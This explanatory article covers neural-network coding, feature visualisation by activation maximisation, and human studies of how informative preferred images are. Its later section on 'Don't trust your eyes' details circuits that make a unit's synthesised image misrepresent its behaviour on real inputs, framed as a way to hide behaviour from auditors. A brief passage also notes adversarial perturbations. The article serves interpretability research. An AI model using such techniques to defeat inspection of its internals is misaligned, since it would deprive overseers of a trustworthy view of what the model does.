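# What the preferred stimuli of hidden units show about local and distributed coding in neural networks

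## Local and distributed codes, and the preferred stimulus of a unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Each of these numbers is the activation of a hidden unit, or neuron, and the unit's preferred stimulus is the input that makes its activation highest. Researchers synthesise such inputs, or search datasets for them, and use them as evidence about how a network represents information. The code is local if single units stand for single things, and distributed if each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Psychologists and physiologists were debating whether the brain uses local or distributed codes long before today's networks existed, and most of the definitions come from them.

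### What a hidden unit computes

A unit receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, b), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the activation. A common choice for f is the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the network's outputs are accurate. Nobody assigns a meaning to a hidden unit, so researchers have to find out after training what it does.

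Among all inputs of a given overall size, the one that maximises a unit's weighted sum has the same proportions as its weights. The weights of a unit in the first hidden layer therefore act as a template, which is the unit's preferred stimulus. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, similarly describe such units as responding most strongly to one specific stimulus and more weakly to a range of similar ones. Deeper in the network, the template applies to the activations of other units instead of pixels, and no simple formula gives the picture or text that fits it best.

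In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the classic work on images, a unit's weights cover only a small patch, perhaps three pixels by three. The network applies the same weights at every position, which produces a grid of activations showing where in the picture the template fits. Each grid is called a channel, and "neuron" in this literature usually means a whole channel. A layer may have hundreds of channels. The next layer applies its own templates to all these grids at once. The grids get coarser from layer to layer, so deeper units respond to larger regions of the original picture. The last layer typically has one output unit for each category the network must recognise, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". This output layer is local by design, and the dispute is about the layers between the input and the output.

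A transformer, the architecture of current language models, works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of sums, applies a nonlinearity to each sum, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons. Because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, there is some reason to expect features to line up with single neurons (the list has a "privileged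 basis"). The network uses the final layer's vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. An MLP neuron's preferred stimulus is a stretch of text in which its activation peaks at one token.

### The question in physiology

Physiologists who record from single brain cells have long shown an animal many stimuli and noted which one makes a cell fire most. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that preferred a line at a particular angle. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) recounts that they described a hierarchy in which cells at each stage are more selective about the stimulus and more tolerant of where it falls on the retina. In 1965 they wrote that it was anyone's guess how far such analysis could go. In a 1967 book, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the hierarchy extends to "gnostic"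 neurons, each responsible for a complete perception, such as that of a face or a hand.

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told around 1969 in a course at MIT. A fictitious neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, in any pose or medium. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but no longer has any concept of his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. In the popular version, only one cell responds to each grandmother. Gross defines the term more broadly, allowing many cells to respond to the same grandmother, provided that they all respond alike.

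In the early 1970s, Gross and his colleagues reported that some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys fire selectively to faces or to hands. But even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of other faces, though more weakly.

Researchers found much stronger candidates in people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures on average and identified those that made at least one cell respond. In a later session, on the same day or soon after, they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those images. This procedure resembles how researchers now use a network's top-activating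 examples, but with a far smaller dataset. One hippocampal cell fired to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and the rest from clusters of cells that the electrodes could not separate. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 were invariant, meaning that they responded across different views of the same person, animal, building or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Six of those eight came from clusters, so some of the double responses may come from two neighbouring cells. The researchers did not claim that any cell codes uniquely for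 one thing. They could test only a tiny part of all possible stimuli in half an hour, and they took finding a picture that drives a cell in so short a time as a sign that the cell probably responds to other things too. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, reads these recordings as evidence for sparse coding and treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea. Roy (2020) disputed that verdict in a published commentary.

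### The same four objects in three codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that most later writers start from. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities. A sparse code lies between the two, with only a few units active for any one input, though each unit may help to represent several inputs. Four units are enough to show the difference, with activations listed in order from unit 1 to unit 4.

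| Object | Local code | Sparse code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 |
| car | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.7, 1, 0.8, 0.4 |
| cup | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.7, 1, 0.8 |
| tree | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.6, 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 1 |

Suppose making a picture of an object fainter lowers all the activations by the same proportion. In the local code, any activity in unit 1 means a cat. In the sparse code, an activation of 0.6 in unit 1 could mean a faint cat or a clear tree, and distinguishing them requires checking the other units, since a cat also activates unit 2 and a tree also activates unit 4. In the distributed code, every object activates every unit, so objects can be distinguished only by the proportions among the four activations.

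Some writers distinguish local from distributed codes solely by whether a unit's activity can be interpreted on its own. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) quotes two of them. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1995 that a unit's activity can be interpreted directly if the code is local, but that interpreting it in a distributed code also requires knowing the state of other units. Jeffrey Elman wrote more cautiously in the same year that, when representations are distributed, looking at single hidden units typically yields no interpretable information. Roy himself holds that a unit is local if its activity has meaning on its own, and that nothing else is required.

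The test depends on what one counts as a thing. Spratling and Johnson object that if somebody invents words for the preferred stimuli of the units in a distributed code, the code becomes local by definition, although nothing in the network has changed. A standard illustration is the interactive activation model of reading, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has units for strokes, letters and words. The word "time" activates several letter units, each of which also takes part in many other words. For Roy the letter units are local, because each has a clear label. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to Jeffrey Bowers's defence of grandmother cells, say that these units are local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. They conclude that a code is local or distributed only relative to a stated set of entities.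 This seems right, and it matters for image networks, where a channel whose preferred image is a dog's snout may be a local code for snouts and also part of a distributed code for dogs.

The word "superposition" has two unrelated uses in discussions of distributed codes. The older use refers to the superposition catastrophe, in which two patterns are active at once and their sum may not be enough to identify them. For example, if the units of the sparse code above could only be on or off, a cat with a cup and a car with a tree would both switch on all four units. In the newer use, superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, which causes some interference between them.

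### Things per unit, and units per thing

The definitions conflate how many things a unit responds to with how many units respond to a given thing, though the two can vary separately. A strictly local code requires each unit to respond to one thing, but whether each thing must also have only one unit is disputed. Hinton and colleagues' wording, one element per entity, suggests that it must. Roy and Gross both allow copies, as did Lettvin's story. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* gives a practical argument for copies in the brain, which is that if a handful of electrodes finds a cell for Jennifer Aniston, there are probably many more. Spratling and Johnson point out that copies are a problem for classifying codes by the number of active units. Two units with identical weights are always active together, so the code would have to be classified as distributed,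 while others would call it a local code with a duplicate unit.

Physiologists have a measure for each count. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* separates "lifetime" sparseness, which describes one unit over many images, from "population" sparseness, which describes many units during one image. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* gives a usual index for a single neuron, the activity fraction. With responses r₁ to rₙ to n stimuli, it is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

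a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

Here a is the activity fraction, not an activation. A low value means the unit responds strongly to only a few stimuli. Unit 1 in the table scores 0.25 in the local code, about 0.47 in the sparse code and about 0.92 in the distributed code. Applying the same formula along a row, to the four units' responses to the cat, gives the same three values, but only because the example is symmetrical.

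A small fraction of active cells can still be a large number of cells. Plaut and McClelland report a 2008 estimate by Quian Quiroga and others that a familiar object activates about two in every thousand neurons of the medial temporal lobe. The lobe has around a billion neurons, so one object would activate about two million of them, and each cell was estimated to respond to between 50 and 150 objects. This code is very sparse by the fraction of active cells, but the number of cells per object and the number of objects per cell are both far above one.

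A preferred stimulus identifies one thing a unit responds to, but gives little information about how many things the unit responds to. If the few inputs that activate a unit most strongly are plainly unrelated, the unit responds to more than one thing. If they are all cats, the unit may also respond to other things, because these inputs show only the top of its range. In the table, the cat is unit 1's preferred stimulus in all three codes.

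The arithmetic of a single unit also shows that two units can have the same preferred stimulus but differ greatly in selectivity. If a first-layer unit has a rectifier, and its weights and inputs are scaled to length one, its activation is cos θ + b, or zero where that is negative, where θ is the angle between the input and the weights and b is the bias. With a bias of zero, the unit responds to every input within 90 degrees of its preferred stimulus, and an input 60 degrees away still produces half the maximum activation. With a bias of −0.9, the preferred stimulus is the same, but the unit responds only to inputs within about 26 degrees of it.

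Testing more inputs helps, but Plaut and McClelland are right that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing all possible things. Their example is a monkey cell that responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. It may have been responding to the whole face, or to some aspect of it that the other faces in the set lacked. The result also depends on how active a unit must be to count as responding. In the reading model, the unit for "blue" becomes partly active when the input is "blur", so it responds to one word or two depending on the threshold.

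A unit's preferred stimulus is no evidence of how many units encode a given thing. It depends on the unit's own weights and the layers that feed it, not on the other units in its layer. Adding a thousand copies of a cat unit to its layer, or a thousand units that respond to cats among many other things, would not change the original unit's preferred stimulus.

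## Synthesising the input that excites a unit most

Activation maximisation searches for the preferred stimulus of a unit deep in a network. It starts from a random input and changes it step by step to raise the unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method, and researchers have since used its images to argue that single units detect faces, cats and many other things. The image depends on the unit, but also on the starting input and the restrictions that keep the result looking like a picture.

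### Following the gradient

The search uses the same calculus as training. In training, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the network's error would change with each weight. Here it works out how the unit's activation a(x) would change with each number in the input x, such as the brightness of a pixel. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The procedure is as follows:

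1. Fix the weights of a trained network and choose a unit.
2. Fill the input with random values.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the input.
4. Move every input value a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Apply a restriction, such as shrinking the input back to an allowed size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the activation stops rising.

Many versions express the restriction as a penalty:

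x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The penalty R(x) is large for unwanted kinds of images, and λ sets its weight. Each step follows the gradient of the activation minus λ times the gradient of the penalty.

A unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, with no nonlinearity, shows why the search must be restricted. Doubling the input doubles the activation, so an unrestricted search never ends. Among inputs of length 1, the best is (0.6, 0.8), the weights divided by their length, and its activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The search also finds this input from other starting points, such as (1, 0), where the activation is 3 and the gradient is (3, 4). Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.0. The next two steps reach 4.6 and 4.8. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty on squared length, with λ = 2.5, gives the same input.

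Erhan and colleagues applied the method to networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran nine searches per unit, each from a different random image, and most ended in roughly the same pattern with a similar activation. This surprised the researchers, since the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the input and could have many peaks. Some of the patterns looked like corners or distorted digits. When they fed each unit's pattern to the other units, they found that the response to a pattern was mostly specific to the unit that produced it. They concluded that interpreting single units is possible, "perhaps counter-intuitively".

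The agreement between searches is good evidence that each of these units had one dominant peak. But on modestly larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single optimum, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were so simple.

### Units with two causes

Suppose that a = (1, 0) is the pattern for a cat and b = (0, 1) is the pattern for a car. The two patterns are orthogonal and have length 1. The product a·x measures how well the input x fits the cat pattern, and b·x measures how well it fits the car pattern. The table gives the activations, for inputs of length 1, of three units that combine a·x and b·x differently. The equal blend of the two patterns is (0.71, 0.71).

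| What the unit computes | Cat alone | Car alone | Equal blend | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a·x, b·x) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | Cat or car, depending on the start |
| max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | Blend, if the start fits both patterns a little |
| max(0, a·x + b·x − 1.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | Blend, if the start activates the unit |

The unit that takes the larger of the two responses has two peaks. A search that starts nearer to the cat ends at the cat, so anyone who runs only that search will see a clean picture of a cat and miss the car. The unit that adds two rectified responses has one peak, at the blend, although it also responds well to the cat or the car alone. Every search that starts with some response to both patterns ends at the blend. If the starting input produces a response to the cat but b·x is below zero, the rectifier removes the car from the gradient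 and the search stops at the cat, even though a slight move towards the car would raise the activation further.

The unit in the last row responds only to the combination, yet it has the same preferred stimulus as the unit above it. A picture that mixes two things therefore does not show whether the unit responds to each of them separately or only to both together. Testing the network on a cat alone and a car alone would distinguish the two cases.

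### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

With large photographs, limiting the overall size of the input is not enough. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, gives an example from CaffeNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. An unrestricted search for the input that most excites the "bell pepper" output produces fine-grained noise, which the network labels a bell pepper although a person sees nothing in it.

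The number of pixels explains much of this. A CaffeNet image has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or about 155,000 numbers. If changing any one of them by 1 changed the activation by 0.01, then changing all of them by 0.01, each in the direction that increases the activation, would raise it by about 15. Following the gradient finds such combinations because it adjusts each number separately. Training does not push the network to suppress its response to them, because photographs do not contain them. A search that starts from a photograph can exploit the same weakness. For example, barely visible changes to a picture of a school bus can make a network classify it as an ostrich.

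*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) describes the remedies in a common framework. Each step of the search can combine a move towards a more typical image, a move towards a higher activation and a little random noise. The unrestricted search uses only the move towards a higher activation. Blurring, penalties and image generators all serve as the move towards a more typical image, so each of them is a prior, an assumption about what images should look like. The noise makes repeated searches end at different images.

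### Smoothing, jitter and the frequency spectrum

The simplest priors discourage fine detail. Blurring the image slightly at every step smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels before they build up, but it also softens real edges. A penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels, suppresses noise with less damage to sharp edges.

With jitter, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A noise pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in the right place loses its effect after a shift of one or two pixels, while an eye or a wheel still excites the unit. Over many steps, only the patterns that tolerate such changes accumulate.

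Nguyen and colleagues point out in the survey that these methods correct only the local statistics of an image. The "bell pepper" picture becomes recognisable, but it shows pieces of shiny green skin scattered across the frame. Adding another fragment easily raises the activation, so the search often produces many ostrich heads instead of a whole ostrich. Such an image makes it hard to tell whether the network had learned the shape of the whole object or only its parts.

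MACO (Thomas Fel and colleagues, 2023) restricts the image's frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). In natural photographs, coarse waves are strong and fine ones weak. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which prevents it from adding too much contrast in fine detail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the first method to work on large modern networks without a learned model of images. The restriction is mild, since an image can have a natural spectrum without looking natural.

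Researchers have not settled on one method. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that existing methods still often produce repetitive patterns and artefacts, so they make the synthetic image match the statistics of real ones. *SALVE* (December 2025) still uses older techniques, combining a penalty on large pixel values, total variation regularisation and random transformations, but applies them to learned features instead of neurons.

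### Searching through an image generator

A stronger prior restricts the search to images that a second network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a photograph-like image. Its training task was to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet's sixth layer, well enough that a third network could not tell the copies from real photographs. The search leaves the pixels alone and changes the code y:

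y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

Here G(y) is the generator's image and ‖y‖ is the length of the code. The gradient runs from the unit back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. A small change in the code alters the whole picture coherently, so the results show complete lamps, birds and lipsticks with realistic colours. The researchers also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

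They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable the image was. The published images are therefore recognisable and activate their units strongly, but they may not be the images that activate those units most.

With a generator this good, a picture of a bird could reflect the generator's training rather than what the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks, each on 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for one network, their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then produced jumbled, miscoloured or blurred pictures for the output units of the altered categories. It had been trained on ordinary photographs, so these defects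 must have come from the units.

Another experiment examined units whose synthesised pictures showed patches of fur instead of a whole animal. For five categories, including school bus and tabby cat, the researchers moved the standard views into new categories and retrained the network. The pictures for the new categories' units showed whole buses and standing cats. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs were standard views, which explains why the original unit's picture did not show a standard view.

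Both experiments are convincing for output units, where the researchers know in advance what the unit should respond to. They don't know this for hidden units. The images synthesised for a scene classifier's hidden units mostly agreed with labels that people had written after looking at real photographs. For one unit labelled as a detector of television screens, the images also showed people on television. But the generator produced poor images of human and animal faces, and its images got worse as the classifier's architecture became less like CaffeNet's. A poor image may therefore be due more to the generator than to the unit.

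### Looking for more than one peak

The generator method usually produced the same composition wherever it started. For the "cardoon" output, a thistle-like plant, the images were close-ups of one or a few flowers on a green background, much like the nine real photographs that activated the unit most. Random photographs of cardoons are far more varied. Nguyen and colleagues later added a learned model of which codes are typical, plus a little noise at each step, and the images became more diverse. Other researchers synthesise several images at once and add a reward for differences between them. They have to choose how different the images should be and how to measure the difference.

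A more systematic approach is to choose different starting points for the search deliberately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) derives them from real images. For an output unit, it uses the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's category. For a hidden unit, it uses the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. It groups the images by how similarly they activate the network, averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and starts one search from each blurry average.

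For the "grocery store" output, the results include rows of produce, a checkout and a shopfront seen from the car park. A single search from noise would have shown one of these or a jumble. The hand-picked examples of hidden units show little variety in the first two layers and increasing variety from the third layer up. The researchers chose the number of groups, usually ten, so it does not measure how many things a unit responds to.

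One of their experiments gave the result expected of a unit that takes the larger of two responses. They mixed two photographs from the same category, such as ostrich heads against the sky and ostriches far off on a plain, in varying proportions and started searches from the mixtures. The searches usually ended in one type of picture or the other, rarely in a hybrid. Different starting images can also lead to the same type of picture, though. For one hidden unit, searches that began from average images resembling a photocopier and a truck both ended in a yellow dog.

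### Sampling with a diffusion model

The strongest published results of 2026 come from a method that gives up on finding a single best image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it gradually. At each step, their method nudges the emerging picture in the direction that raises the activation s(x). This is meant to draw images x with probability

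q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how common the image is among natural images and β sets the strength of the nudge. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this distribution stays closest to natural images.

For the cat-and-car unit that adds two responses, suppose that one photograph in 100 shows a cat, one in 100 shows a car, one in 100,000 shows both in equal measure, and the unit responds to nothing else. At β = 8, about 97% of the samples show a cat or a car alone, and a viewer would correctly infer that the unit responds to either. At β = 20, about two thirds show the blend. As β increases further, nearly all the samples become blends, concentrated at the single peak that activation maximisation looks for.

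The researchers compared their method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that excite the unit. They tested 100 features that a second, sparse network had learned from the activations of DINOv3, an image model released in 2025, rather than single neurons. At comparable levels of activation, their method's images scored 0.58 on one automatic measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On another measure, they scored about the same as DiffExplainer's. People also rated their method's images as clearer on average.

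The developers ran these tests themselves and did not include *VITAL*. They also describe MACO as optimising pixels directly under random transformations, which is not how it normally works, so they may have compared their method with a weaker version. The prior matters here too, since the first quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 when they replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces.

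One of their examples shows what a preferred stimulus can miss. At moderate activations, the samples for one feature showed green surfaces and painted lines, like those of a tennis court. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball in varied surroundings. The image with the highest activation alone would have suggested a ball detector and hidden the feature's response to courts.

### What researchers concluded about the code

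The most famous synthesised images come from a network that Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained at Google and described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). They wanted to know whether a unit as specific as a "grandmother neuron" could arise without anybody telling the network what a face is. They trained the network to reconstruct unlabelled images, one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, from a sparse code. It had a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

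"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tested how well each unit in a network separated 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other images, using the most accurate of 20 thresholds for each unit. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple templates cut from the training images scored 74%. When the network was trained without the images in which a face detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so its accuracy depended on the faces in the training data. The same procedure found a unit that detected cat faces with about 75% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with about 77%.

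The team then synthesised the preferred stimulus of each unit. The pictures show a blurry face, a cat's face and a human torso, and the researchers took them as confirmation that the network had learned these concepts. The result was striking for 2011, and it shows that training without labels can produce a unit whose preferred stimulus is a cat. But the picture looks the same whether the unit is a good detector or a poor one. The face unit made about 6,800 errors on 37,000 images, roughly half as many as a rule that never reports a face. The cat unit made only about 28% fewer errors than a rule that never reports a cat. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose each unit by its score on the same images they used to report its performance.

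The pictures also do not show that the network relied on one unit for cats. Le and colleagues reported the best unit, but did not report how many others responded to cats or how much better a combination of units would do. For object recognition, they trained classifiers on the whole top layer.

The clearer images of 2016 led to more careful claims. Nguyen and colleagues opened their generator paper with the Halle Berry cell and the question of local and distributed codes, but concluded only that the images show what each neuron has learned to detect. Their most recognisable pictures came from output units, which are local by design. In the multifaceted work, Nguyen and colleagues went further and suggested that some hidden units belong to a distributed code. One unit in the sixth layer produced what looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that excited it most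 contained both, as well as whales and sharks, so the researchers proposed labelling it "something underwater". They thought that such units might represent broad concepts that help to classify many kinds of image.

They also suggested that their grouping might have failed to separate the turtles from the divers. Two further techniques for tracing which pixels drive a unit did not settle the question. A unit that adds its responses to turtles and divers would produce the turtle-diver blend, but so would a unit that needs both. The real photographs are better evidence, because some show a turtle with no diver. Even so, whether the unit represents one thing or several depends on whether "something underwater" counts as a single category.

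Units whose preferred stimuli have no such obvious common label are harder to reconcile with a local code. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described one in *Zoom In*, the opening article of Distill's "Circuits" series. Both the synthesised images and the top photographs for this unit, in the classifier InceptionV1, showed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* argues that the unit did not detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars, since some images contained whiskers and eyes and others contained shiny bodywork. It calls such neurons polysemantic. Here the images do support the conclusion about this unit, because the stimuli that excite it most are plainly unrelated, but they do not show how common such units are.

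In a recent pilot test, Zhou and colleagues drew four images for each of 100 random DINOv3 neurons, and the language model GPT-5.4 judged how clearly the four shared a concept. By this rough measure, only 28% of the neurons passed the researchers' threshold, compared with 74% of the learned features. The neurons' low rate could mean that they respond to a mix of things, but it could also mean that they respond to a single texture or shape that has no name.

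## Testing whether preferred images inform a viewer

A clear picture of a bird may still give a viewer the wrong idea of what a unit does. Researchers can check by showing people a unit's preferred images and asking them to predict its response to photographs they have not seen. If the images are informative, people will do better than guessing. Researchers first ran such tests on hidden units in 2020, and synthesised images were at best as useful as plain photographs. Later work examined whether the images can mislead viewers, and how much anyone could learn from a unit's maximum even in principle.

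### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1, the classifier in which *Zoom In* described a unit for cats and cars. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, along with two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the photograph that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

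In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset. Without any images to learn from, they scored close to 50%. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to help more than the synthesised images.

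In a second experiment, 23 participants predicted correctly 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. Those who knew convolutional networks well did no better than the others. The first experiment had also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked because their synthesised images looked easy to interpret. The picked channels were slightly easier to predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

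The participants had to make predictions about photographs, which could give photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that these images are meant to explain how a network handles natural inputs. This is a good reply, because a unit's response to images that never occur outside a search has little to do with what the unit represents in normal use.

A more serious problem is that viewers can choose correctly by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, a viewer can reject that photograph without knowing what the channel responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect in two other networks. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's range (ranked 25,000th out of 50,000), which carry almost no information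 about the unit. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 62 participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For a vision transformer, 46 participants did so in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

One condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem, because participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. They scored about 65% with a synthesised image and 73% with a photograph. Photographs were still more informative, but a single preferred image of either kind was much less informative than the headline figures suggest.

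Even a perfect score would not mean that a unit responds to only one thing. If a unit's nine top photographs show five cats and four cars, a viewer choosing between a new photograph of a cat and one of a tree will correctly pick the cat. Borowski and colleagues also made the choice as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. They wanted to find an upper limit on how helpful the preferred images could be, so their figures do not apply to photographs that activate a channel moderately.

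### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The photographs that activate a unit most can leave the cause of its response unclear. If they all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Supporters of activation maximisation had argued that a synthesised image isolates the cause, because the search adds only what raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim, again with InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.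 The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed data from 50 of them for each of five conditions. Each person completed 18 main trials, on units from nine layers.

| Images shown before the choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in combination with synthesised images | 66–67% |

People who saw no preferred images scored 60%, which shows how much they could guess from the photograph alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible would score about 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area. Seeing the unit's preferred images added about seven percentage points to the score without images, whichever kind people saw. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

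Accuracy differed more between units than between kinds of image. A few units were easy to predict, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but accuracy for most was near or just above chance. People also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The square had a fixed size, so it could not cover an eye without covering much around it. A more precise test might give synthesised images an advantage, but this one gave no evidence that they reveal the causes of activation better than photographs do.

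### Changing the image while keeping the behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a unit's synthesised image could be completely wrong. They built a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthesised image shows a doughnut. It combines an existing doughnut unit D, an existing feather unit F and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during a search. In effect, the circuit computes

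A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A has the same activation as the feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A has the same activation as the doughnut unit. The gradient therefore leads to a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy, because the search starts from noise and never produces anything that resembles a real photograph. It was right 99.5% of the time on new images.

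Geirhos and colleagues added the circuit to every output unit of InceptionV1. They could then make the search for a unit's preferred image produce a different unit's image or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit's classifier occasionally made mistakes.

Their second method needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers gave one layer of ResNet-50 extra filters that respond only when activations exceed the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then had almost the same synthesised image, but the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

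Nothing in ordinary training would lead a network to develop either of these devices, so they matter most directly for audits, where a company could alter a network to hide something from an inspector who relies on synthesised images. But the gap in activation that the second method exploits also exists in unaltered networks. A search can push a unit's activation well beyond the range that photographs produce, and training does not ensure that the unit behaves there as it does on photographs.

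### Different paths through an unaltered network

To test whether this matters in practice, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered InceptionV1 processes synthesised images and photographs. They used output units because the category each should respond to is known. If the synthesised image for the "cat" output contains the features that activate this output in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as the photographs do.

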